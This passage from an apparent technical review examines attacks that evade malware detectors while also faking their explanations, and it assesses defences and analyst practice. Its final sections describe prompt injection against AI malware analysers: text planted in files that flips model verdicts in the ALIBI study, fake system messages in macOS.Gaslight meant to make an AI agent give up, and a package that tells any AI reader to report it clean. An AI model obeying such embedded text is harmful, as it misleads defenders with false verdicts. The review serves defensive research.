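SHAP helped most in the code section, where the best block worked more than three times as often as the worst. In the data section, an attacker who used the first block would have done nearly as well without SHAP. Changing a header region evaded the detector about 75% of the time, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this change compromises the file, so that figure doesn't apply to working malware.

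Changes to regions with large shares worked about as well whether the share's sign indicated goodware or malware. The attack in effect used the attribution to find where the detector was sensitive. An attacker who wants to change both the verdict and the explanation would also need the signs, because a share of −2 and a share of +2 look quite different to an analyst.

Aryal and colleagues used 100 malware files as the background for SHAP, so a share describes how a file differs from other malware. A trait that nearly all malware has could get a share close to zero even if it separates malware from goodware. Aryal and colleagues did not measure explanations after evasion.

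Both of these attacks need white-box access. In 2020, Rosenberg and colleagues had already proposed an attack that doesn't. The attacker trains their own detector, uses an explainer to rank its features by importance for a given malicious program, and then edits by hand the important features that are easiest to change. This depends on what Rosenberg and colleagues call transferability of explainability, the claim that similar features are important to detectors trained on different data with different feature sets.

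The paper presents its attack as the first to produce runnable malware against detectors that combine several interdependent types of feature. Editing by hand keeps the number of changes small and lets the attacker avoid features when changing them would also change others. The attack was designed to get a benign verdict, not to control the explanation of the altered program.

This kind of transferability helps plain evasion more than it helps the joint attack. An attacker who only wants to evade detection can choose edits from a rough list of important features, but one who also wants to imitate a goodware attribution needs the size and sign of each feature's share under the defender's own explainer. In the ADV² experiments, images made to fool one explainer often failed against another, even on the same network.

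### What the attacker can observe

White-box access doesn't always give the attacker useful gradients. An EMBER-style detector is made of decision trees, so its score and SHAP attributions change only when a feature crosses a threshold. If a tree splits on whether a file's entropy is above 6.8, raising the entropy from 6.2 to 6.5 doesn't change that tree's contribution to either. Both terms of the joint objective therefore have zero gradient almost everywhere. An attacker can read the thresholds from the trees, but still has to search for a combination of threshold crossings that leaves the program working.

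A common workaround is to train a neural network as a stand-in for the detector and use its gradients. The stand-in may match the detector's verdicts without matching its attributions. Suppose two suspicious traits always occur together in the training data. One detector might rely only on the first trait and another only on the second. They would agree on every program that has both traits or neither, but their attributions would have nothing in common. Yang and colleagues achieved 97% agreement on verdicts, which does not show that the attributions agree.

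Without a reliable stand-in for the detector, the attacker depends on what the detector returns. A verdict shows only which side of the threshold the score is on. A score gives more information, because with a complete explainer it equals the sum of the features' shares plus a constant, but it doesn't show how that sum divides among the features. The attacker can use either one to find programs that evade detection, but can't tell which of them have an attribution like goodware's. To search directly for programs that meet both goals, the attacker needs every query to return the file's attribution as well as its verdict.

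An attacker who sees scores could in principle compute SHAP and LIME attributions, which only require querying the detector, but many of the altered feature vectors these methods have to score correspond to no file. The defender can feed such vectors straight into the detector, while an outsider can only submit files. The lack of a way to turn vectors into programs therefore hinders the attacker here too.

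This obstacle is smaller when the detector reads raw bytes, because a static scanner judges a file whether or not the file runs. Yang and colleagues needed an average of about 67 queries per program to find the critical places from verdicts alone. Agreement between their stand-ins and the seven products they could follow over time fell only from 97.5% to 95.9% in seven months.

The regions they recovered are a kind of explanation reconstructed from outside the detector. They show which bytes an alarm depends on, but not how much each byte raised or lowered the score, or how a defender's explainer would attribute the verdict on a file that has already evaded. Buying a product that displays attributions might not help if it displays them only for files it flags. The attacker would then see attributions for every failed attempt but none for the files that evade, which are the only ones whose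 attributions matter for a joint attack.

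## Tests of explanations as an alarm for evasion

A malware author gains from a goodware-like attribution only if the file's attribution would otherwise expose it. Suppose that explanations expose an attack on the verdict alone with probability *p* and never expose a joint attack on the verdict and explanation. The joint attack is then worthwhile only if the extra work it takes is less than *p* times the value of getting the file through. No analyst can read the attribution of every file, so *p* depends largely on whether a program can scan attributions for signs of evasion.

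### An alarm trained on SHAP signatures

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built such a program for image classifiers. They reasoned that attacks mostly change fragile features, which predict the class well but shift under tiny changes to the input, and mostly leave sturdier features, such as a car's wheels, intact. If an attack makes a classifier label a car as a cat, the features credited for that verdict should therefore be an odd mixture of cat and car features.

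Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons just before the network's output, because these neurons respond to patterns larger than single pixels. Each neuron gets one SHAP value per class. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 such neurons and ten classes, which gives 640 numbers per image, a list they call the image's signature. A second network, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, gave 1,280 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish the signatures of ordinary images from those of attacked ones.

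The alarm's area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test the alarm on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left one attack at a time out of the training data. The areas hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. However, they counted the same algorithm with a different measure of distance as a separate attack, so the training data could still contain a close variant of the omitted attack.

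SHAP may also add less to the alarm than it seems to. If the last layer only multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results, a neuron's SHAP value for a class's raw score is that weight times the difference between the neuron's output and its average output. All 640 SHAP values can then be calculated from the 64 outputs, so an alarm trained on the outputs would have the same information. Fidel and colleagues don't report comparing such an alarm with theirs. Their result shows that attacks leave a trace inside the network, but it might be detectable without SHAP.

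None of the attacks took the alarm into account. Fidel and colleagues left testing attacks that do to future work and noted that it would not be trivial, because computing SHAP values isn't differentiable. This may not be much of an obstacle, since ADV² fooled MASK, which has no formula for its map. An attacker with white-box access could also ignore SHAP and push the neurons' outputs towards those for an ordinary cat image. Fidel and colleagues say that the best defences of the time fell short against attackers who adapted to them.

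The design could work for a neural malware detector such as MalConv, but not for an EMBER-style set of decision trees, which has no layer of neurons to explain. In a neural detector, it might also catch some joint attacks, because an attacker who copied only the feature-level attribution that an analyst sees could still leave an unusual pattern deeper in the network.

### Whether explanations point to the attacker's changes

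Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tested on malware and images whether the explanation of an evasive sample attributes the wrong verdict to the features the attacker changed. For malware, they added features to each sample's feature vector until the detector classified it as benign, then explained the verdict with LIME. They did not build any files from the altered vectors. They called the link between the changes and the verdict strong if more than half of the changed features pushed towards benign.

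Across eight models, an average of 45% of the evasive samples had a weak link, but the share differed greatly between types of data. The sandbox data in the table record which system calls, files and libraries 40,000 Windows programs used while running.

| Data | Models | Evasive samples with a weak link |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, static features | Boosted trees, neural network | 5%, 3% |
| Sandbox behaviour | Neural network, logistic regression, random forest, decision tree, extra trees | 65%, 65%, 64%, 33%, 67% |
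| MNIST images | Convolutional network | 56% |

The 45% figure depends heavily on how carelessly the attacker chose the changes, so it is not the rate at which explanations miss an evasion. On average, 36% of the changes pushed the detector back towards the correct verdict, and an explainer that reports this is working correctly.

The measure also counts features regardless of the size of their shares. If an attacker adds ten features, one with a share of −7 and nine with shares of +0.1, the link is weak because only one of the ten points towards goodware. Yet the −7 may be the most noticeable entry in the attribution.

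Amich and Eshete then used explanations to choose which features to change. The average share of weak links fell to about 19%, and four of the five sandbox detectors no longer caught any of the altered malware. A more skilful plain attack therefore tends to leave a clearer trace of its changes. For the random forest and the extra trees, however, about half of the links stayed weak. Amich and Eshete suggest that LIME's linear approximation may explain such complex models poorly.

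Even a strong link would not show that explanations can serve as an alarm, because the study didn't compare evasive malware with goodware. Explanations of legitimate programs also count ordinary features as evidence that the program is benign, so this is suspicious only if the defender knows that the attacker added the feature. A defender who has only the altered file can't tell which features were added.

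### Attributions without an attacker

An alarm has to distinguish the effects of an attack from variation in attributions that occurs without one. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) show in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that this variation can be large. To calculate a feature's share of the score, SHAP estimates the score with some features missing, and there are two common ways to fill in the missing values.

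Interventional SHAP fills in missing feature values with values from other files. It may combine one program's header with another's byte statistics, so the detector scores a mixture that no real program would produce. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of files that share the known features. This avoids impossible mixtures, but it gives features credit for their correlation with other features.

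Mohseni and colleagues proved that when *m* − 1 unused features carry exactly the same information as the one feature a detector uses, conditional SHAP gives each of the *m* features 1/*m* of the credit. For example, if an entropy measurement raised the score by 0.6 and two unused features duplicated its information, each of the three would get 0.2.

Features that are only loosely related can cause the same problem. Suppose a detector adds 4 to the score if trait *B* is present and does not use trait *R*. Half of all files have *B*, so its average contribution is 2. If 80% of the files with *R* also have *B*, the average contribution among files with *R* is 3.2. Conditional SHAP gives *R* half of the difference between these averages, which is +0.6. In a dataset where only 20% of the files with *R* have *B*, the average among them is 0.8 and *R* gets −0.6. *R* therefore looks suspicious with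 the first dataset and reassuring with the second, although the detector and the program are the same.

Related features are common in real data. In EMBER's 2018 dataset, Mohseni and colleagues found that byte frequencies, strings and byte entropy were correlated, probably because packing, file size and the choice of compiler affect all of them. To test the effect of redundancy, they added exact copies of features to this dataset. With 20 features and one copy of each, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit under one tree-based detector, close to the predicted 50%. In tests with up to 100 copies per feature group, results under another type of tree-based detector were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others gaining some.

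The experiment is harder to interpret than the theorem. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how each learning method chose among the duplicates, which implies that they retrained the trees with the duplicates present. The retrained trees may have used the duplicates, in which case SHAP's attributions to those duplicates would be correct. Even so, SHAP gave different explanations for equally accurate detectors.

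These problems matter more to an analyst, who wants to know what makes the program suspicious, than to an automatic alarm. The alarm can work even if the attributions highlight the wrong features, as long as they differ consistently between goodware and evasive malware. But it could fail when the developer retrains the detector or the mix of files changes, because the attributions for ordinary files may shift too.

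### Comparing several explainers

Because ADV² transferred poorly between explainers, Zhang and colleagues suggested running several complementary explainers on each input, so that an attack tailored to one would produce abnormal explanations from the others. They proposed this ensemble as a direction for research and did not test it.

An attacker who knew about the ensemble would include every explainer in the objective:

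prediction loss + λ₁ × (explanation loss for explainer 1) + … + λₖ × (explanation loss for explainer *k*)

Fooling the whole ensemble takes at least as much effort as fooling the member that is hardest to fool, just as a joint attack takes at least as much effort as plain evasion. It might not take much more if the explainers are similar, as the backdoor experiments suggested, so an ensemble probably needs explainers that work in very different ways.

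The defender also has to decide how to combine results from different explainers. Suppose each of four explainers wrongly flags 1% of goodware, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If all four must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the attacker only has to fool one explainer. Majority voting would fall in between.

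Disagreement alone is a poor sign of an attack because, as Bhusal and colleagues found, explainers often disagree even without one. The defender would have to train the ensemble to recognize normal disagreement and run every explainer on every file. SHAP and LIME would add considerably to the computation because they query the detector many times.

### Explainers trained on ADV² inputs

Zhang and colleagues did test a second defence, adversarial interpretation distillation. They applied it to RTS, the explainer that uses a trained network to draw its maps. During training, they made an ADV² version of each image and minimised

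usual training loss − distance between the maps of the original and attacked images

The minus sign rewards the explainer for producing different maps for the two images, which makes it harder for an attack to keep the original map. The retrained explainer gave clearly different maps for original and attacked images, while its maps of ordinary images hardly changed. It also responded more strongly when random noise caused the classifier to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues support these results with example pictures and map distances, but they don't use the distances to build an alarm with measured detection and false-alarm rates.

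The same training objective could backfire for malware, because it rewards any large change in the map. An explainer trained this way might give evasive malware the goodware-like map that the attacker wants. The training should instead reward distance from goodware maps, which is harder to define because legitimate programs vary so much.

The method also needs an explainer with trainable parameters. SHAP and integrated gradients have none because they compute attributions directly from the detector, so a defender using them would have to retrain the detector instead. In either case, the defender has to generate attacks throughout training, and for malware those attacks should correspond to programs that can run. The trained explainer must then withstand a new attack search aimed at it, preferably one that differs from the search used in training.

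### Detectors that resist added benign content

A defender can also make the detector itself harder to evade, and attributions may help identify which detectors are robust. Melis and colleagues reasoned that if a detector's attributions are spread over many features, an attacker who can add only a few features should have little effect. They tested this on two collections of Android apps with five types of detector, all using Drebin's features.

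One study scored how evenly an attribution spreads its credit across features, from 0 if one feature has all the credit to 1 if every feature has an equal share. Four features with shares of 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.2. The study then compared this score with how robust the detector was on the same app as the attacker added more features.

On the older collection, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across detectors. These figures are for an explainer that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and integrated gradients gave similar results. On the newer collection, the correlation was weaker for most detectors. For ridge regression it was 0.18, which doesn't reach the significance level that Melis and colleagues claim for every case.

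Plain gradients did not reliably indicate robustness. In a linear detector they are the same for every app, so they can't show which apps are easier to disguise. For the one non-linear detector on the newer collection, more even gradients were associated with lower robustness (correlation −0.78).

This measure can help a defender choose a detector or find malware that would be easy to disguise. It doesn't reveal whether someone has already disguised a particular file, so it can't serve as an alarm.

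Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin, applies this idea by limiting the size of every weight during training. If no weight can exceed 0.25 in either direction, an attacker must add more than 20 features to bring a malicious app with a score of 5 below the threshold of 0. In white-box tests by Melis and colleagues, the attacker did need more than 20 additions on average. However, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the other detectors when each had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

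The benefit varied between apps. One sample that sent text messages to premium-rate numbers needed 31 added features to evade Sec-SVM. Another needed 39, compared with 31 for the non-linear detector, which already spread credit fairly evenly across that sample's features. These attackers knew the weights, so the test covered adaptive attacks that aimed only to evade detection. But they changed only feature vectors, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM with actual apps by transplanting code into them.

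A stricter linear detector would allow no negative weights, so added features could never lower the score. Suppose such a detector flags programs that score 4 or more, and a malicious program has three traits worth 3, 2 and 1. If the program can't work without the first trait, the attacker has to remove both of the others to get the score down to 3. Evading the detector then already removes half of the score that an explanation would attribute to suspicious traits, which leaves less for a joint attack to change. But harmless traits could no longer offset suspicious ones. A legitimate backup tool that reads and encrypts many files would get no benefit from a valid signature, so the defender would have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

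Other defences leave the weights unrestricted but need more computation. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that smoothing defences, which combine several models or versions of the input, take 4 to 22 times as much computation as an undefended detector. The paper's own defence takes 1.76 times as much. It stores features less precisely when the detector is uncertain, and uses a second model to check the files with the most uncertain verdicts.

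With this defence, 31% to 37% of white-box attacks on EMBER's feature vectors still succeeded, depending on the method. An attacker who knows how the defence works has a reason to look for altered programs that the detector confidently calls benign, because the second check isn't applied to those. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi say the defence held up against adaptive versions of standard attacks, but those attacks altered feature vectors, not programs that had to run.

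They also report that the defended detector correctly classified 91% of benign samples, which they call its accuracy on unaltered data. It therefore raised a false alarm on the other 9%.

### False alarms when most files are benign

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi cite an estimate that large organisations analyse 10 to 100 million files a day. Even at the low end, a 9% false-alarm rate would produce about 900,000 false alarms a day. An alarm based on explanations would have the same problem, because it has to examine every file the detector classifies as benign, and nearly all of those are goodware.

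Suppose an organisation scans 10 million files a day, one in 1,000 is malware, and the detector misses one in 20 of those. These proportions are not based on measurements. The alarm then has to find 500 evasive files among 9.99 million legitimate ones. Suppose it catches 450 of the evasive files, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each file it flags and works eight hours a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed |
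|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,500 | 0.09% | 5,208 |
| 1% | 99,900 | 0.45% | 1,045 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 4.3% | 109 |
| 0.01% | 999 | 31% | 15 |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter alarm would usually catch fewer than 450 of the evasive files. The top row uses a 5% false-alarm rate because Fidel and colleagues report their alarm's detection of each type of attack at that rate. In their CIFAR-10 test, 46% of the images were attacked. With that mixture, about 94% of the alerts would be correct for an alarm that caught 90% of attacks and had a 5% false-alarm rate. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the same alarm's alerts would be correct in the organisation described here.

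An organisation could reduce the burden by checking identical files only once, or by running suspicious files in a sandbox before involving an analyst. Without such measures, most alarms would not be reviewed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a team that could review 1,000 randomly chosen alarms a day would find four or five of the 500 evasive files. The probability *p* that explanations expose a plain evasion would then be about 0.9%, so a joint attack would be worthwhile only if its extra cost were below 0.9% of the value of getting the file through.

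## Evidence from analysts and from malware found in use

The probability *p* also depends on whether anyone looks at the explanation. A detector that classifies a file as benign raises no alert, so analysts may not read the explanation, or the security product may never compute it. The attacker would then only need to change the verdict to get the malware through. This is the main objection to treating the joint attack as a practical threat.

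### When a benign verdict gets a second look

Published accounts of how analysts use explanations support the objection. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) says that an analyst in a security operations centre faces hundreds or thousands of alerts. A good explanation helps the analyst confirm an alert quickly and, after an infection, work out how the attacker got in. In both cases the analyst already has a sign that something is wrong. Three of the five authors work at the security company CrowdStrike, so the account probably reflects practice there. It gives no figure for how often analysts read the explanation of a benign verdict.

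Detailed analysis is also slow. Raff and colleagues say that it takes hours to weeks for one program, far more than the five minutes allowed in the earlier estimate of how many analysts an alarm would need. Software can do some of this work faster, but not fast enough to cover every file, so something has to single out a file before anyone examines it closely. In a demonstration by Cisco, AI agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple piece of malware, whereas deployed detectors have to process billions of items a day.

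A score just below the threshold might do that. An evasion that makes as few changes as possible tends to end up there, because lowering the score further takes more changes. In the earlier worked example, where a score of 0 or more meant malware, plain evasion reached −1 at a cost of 6. If the defender sent every file that scored −1 to an analyst, the attacker could add one more harmless trait, which would bring the score to −2 and the cost to 7. The program with the most goodware-like attribution had a cost of 9 and still scored −1, so it would have gone to the analyst. An attacker who can see scores would therefore respond to this policy by lowering the score, not by working on the explanation. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell how close a file is to the threshold, and would have more use for a convincing explanation.

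Another tool may also flag a file that the detector passed. This happened with macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers. According to *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal on 22 May, and an update to XProtect, Apple's built-in scanner, drew attention to it in early June. XProtect recognised the exact file by its hash. The researchers took the program apart, and VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect it when they wrote their report. They don't mention consulting explanations from those engines, and they had little need to, because they had the file and a good reason to distrust it.

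When one tool flags a file as malware and another classifies it as benign, the explanation of the benign verdict matters only if the analyst uses it to decide which tool is right. In that case, an explanation typical of goodware could lead the analyst to dismiss a correct alarm. A joint attack would probably help a malware author most in this situation.

Investigators may also return to a file after an intrusion. Nadeem and colleagues note that malware analysts use explanations to find the causes of misclassifications, which would include missed malware. By then the malware has already run, so a disguised explanation can only protect the attacker's method. If the attack changed only the verdict, the explanation may attribute much of the benign verdict to whatever the attacker added, which could help the detector's developers find and fix the weakness. An ordinary-looking explanation would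 make that harder, which matters to an attacker who plans to use the same method on other victims.

Sometimes investigators know that an intrusion happened but not which file was responsible. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency Checks* (2026) proposes ranking files in such cases and explaining the ranking. A file that evades the ranking model would rank low, so investigators might reach its explanation late or not at all. Many investigations have no malicious file to find. Raff and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike report in which fewer than 20% of attempted breaches used malware.

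The remaining possibility is an automated check of every attribution, which has the false-alarm problem described earlier.

In all these situations, an explanation adds to *p* only if it exposes a file that the other evidence would not have exposed. In an invented example, analysts recheck five of every 100 evasive files. Other evidence exposes three of the five, and the explanation exposes one of the other two. Then *p* is 1%, although analysts rechecked 5% of the files. Even a survey of how often analysts recheck benign verdicts would therefore give only an upper limit on *p*.

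### Evidence on how people use explanations

Security researchers rarely test explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. Nadeem and colleagues chose 75 studies to represent the field and found that 58% aimed to help a model's users make decisions. They call it alarming that only 14% included a user study. The 14% seems to be a share of the studies that aimed to help users, which would make it about six studies, and they covered many security tasks besides malware detection.

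More recently, Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reported that security professionals given generative AI did no better than beginners working without it, and struggled to catch the tool's mistakes. This claim has weaker support than it appears to. The article summarises the 2026 paper by Raff and colleagues, which makes nearly the same statement and takes it from *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, by Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues.

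In that study, Mattei and colleagues watched 37 beginners try to exploit small vulnerable programs, excluding anyone who had solved more than three such exercises. Participants received a hint every ten minutes and succeeded in 41% of their 51 attempts. Twelve chose to consult language models, with varying success, in interviews held between April 2023 and April 2024. Because the study excluded experienced people, it can't show how professionals perform with generative AI. Exploiting a program is also a different task from judging whether a program is malicious, and the language models available now are much newer.

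Raff and colleagues also discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. They say that teaching people about the risks of AI does not remove this bias, and cite *Misplaced Trust* (2020) by Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, a paper on how machine learning interferes with human decisions in general. Malware analysts may well have the same bias. But they are trained to expect deception and can examine the file with other tools, so researchers need to measure separately how strong the bias is among them.

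Automation bias would make plain evasion more useful, but not necessarily the joint attack. Plain evasion can fool an analyst who trusts a benign verdict without reading the explanation, and a crudely disguised explanation can fool one who reads it but accepts anything plausible. Closely matching a goodware attribution helps the attacker only when the analyst reads carefully enough to notice a poor match, yet still trusts the explainer.

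An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would show analysts three kinds of file that the detector had labelled benign: goodware, malware after plain evasion, and malware after a joint attack. They would compare how often analysts asked for further analysis, with and without the explanation. If analysts questioned 50% of the plain evasions and 30% of the joint attacks, the researchers would need about 93 independent judgements for each kind of attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same analyst are not fully independent, so the study might need more.

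### Explanations written by language models

Some systems now use a language model to explain a verdict in sentences. How an attacker could manipulate the explanation depends on whether the model only explains the verdict or also produces it.

Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, kept detection and explanation separate. A set of boosted decision trees scores the file using EMBER's features, and SHAP calculates each feature's share of the score. The system then adds up the shares within broad groups such as strings, imports and file headers. A small language model writes the explanation from the score, the verdict and the five groups with the largest totals. By their description, the language model never receives text from inside the file, so an attacker would have to change the score and the SHAP values by changing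 the file's features, as in any other joint attack on such a detector.

However, adding up shares within groups could make that easier. In a linear detector, added features can't shrink a malicious feature's share, but they can offset it in the group's total, and explanations that condense the attribution more leave more room for this. If suspicious strings contribute +5 and the attacker adds harmless strings that contribute −7, the group's total is −2, and a reader who sees only the total would take the strings as evidence of goodware.

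Gravereaux and Islam tested the written explanations on 50 files, half of them benign, against reference explanations built from the SHAP values. The best model scored 0.75 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.017 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences. Neither score measures whether the text correctly says which features pointed towards malware and which towards goodware. A sentence that wrongly says a feature pointed towards goodware, the mistake most likely to mislead an analyst, could therefore still score well.

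In the other design, a language model both decides the verdict and writes the rationale. A parser extracts evidence from the file, such as its imported functions, readable strings and metadata. The model reads this evidence as text and returns a verdict, a confidence value and its reasoning in a single answer. The malware author wrote some of that text, and if it changes how the model interprets the file, the verdict and the rationale can both change without a separate attack on an explainer.

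Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested this on malicious Windows programs. They inserted text into each file to give an innocent reason for its suspicious features. The programs never execute this text, and the suspicious features remained visible to the model. The table shows the verdicts of three models on the 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had called malicious before the text was added.

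| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

When Choi and colleagues used blunt instructions to the model instead, none of Gemini's 35 verdicts changed to benign. This suggests that the innocent explanation, rather than the extra text alone, changed the verdicts. The explanation worked less well on Linux malware, where Gemini called 16 of 40 files benign.

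The effect on the other two models is harder to judge. Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, so the middle column may include files that GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 had never classified as malicious. In a separate comparison of confidence values, GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files "suspicious" both before and after the change, so some of its 25 "suspicious or unknown" verdicts may not be downgrades.

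These middle verdicts matter for the objection that explanations go unread. An analyst who receives a file marked "suspicious" has a reason to read the rationale, which the attacker's text may have influenced. Disagreement between tools can also give an analyst a reason to read it. Windows Defender originally detected 39 of the full set of 50 files and missed ten of those after the change, so it still detected at least 29. Gemini called at least 30 of the 50 benign, so the two tools disagreed on at least nine files. An analyst who read Gemini's rationale to resolve the disagreement would find a harmless explanation for the features that made the file suspicious.

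For a detector of this type, changing the explanation as well as the verdict probably takes the attacker very little extra effort. If the model's verdict is based on a description of the program as harmless, its explanation will usually repeat that description. But Choi and colleagues measured only verdicts and confidence, and did not test whether analysts believed the explanations or could distinguish them from explanations for goodware. They also didn't run the altered programs, but argue plausibly that the malware still works because they left its executable code unchanged.

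A written rationale helps the defender because an analyst can check some of its claims. For example, a valid digital signature would support a claim that a known company made the program. Choi and colleagues recommend that the parser verify such claims and label them for the model. They tested a simpler defence, a prompt warning the model that text in the file could come from an attacker. Gemini's benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of the 35. The test used only malware, so it doesn't show how many legitimate programs the warning would cause the model to flag.

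### Text aimed at AI tools in real malware

Malware authors have already tried to interfere with language models that analyse their code. ESET, a security company, found one attempt in a script that the group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET describes the group as aligned with Russia. The script contained a comment that has no effect when the script runs but makes a request of a kind language models refuse. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to stop at the comment before it reached the malicious code, and named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET doesn't say whether the comment ever stopped a scanner.

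The backdoor macOS.Gaslight contains a more elaborate version. SentinelLABS found 38 fake system messages in it, written to look as though they came from the analysis tool and describing failures such as an expired login or a full disk. The apparent aim was to make an AI agent doubt that its session was working and give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korean activity with high confidence. Its report is based on examining the file and gives no results from running the messages through an AI tool, so this case too is evidence only of an attempt.

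An interrupted analysis gives the analyst no false explanation, but it works as well as plain evasion if the defender's system lets through files that have no result. If the system instead sends those files to a person or another scanner, the interruption draws attention to the malware. ESET therefore recommends that missing output trigger further checks, and that no single language model have the authority to declare code safe.

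ESET also describes a case closer to a joint attack. The security company StepSecurity found instructions in a malicious software package for any AI model reading it to ignore the harmful code and report the package as clean. A model that followed them would produce both a false verdict and a false report. Blunt instructions failed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that this attack may not work well on recent models, although Choi and colleagues tested compiled programs, not source code packages.

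None of these cases involved a forged feature attribution. GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight targeted the analysis process, and the package targeted a model's written report. To forge an attribution, an attacker would have to control how an explainer such as SHAP divides a score among the features, whereas adding a comment to a script takes almost no effort and no knowledge of the detector. The cases show that some malware authors expect AI tools to read their files, but not that anyone has used the joint attack against a detector with a separate explainer.
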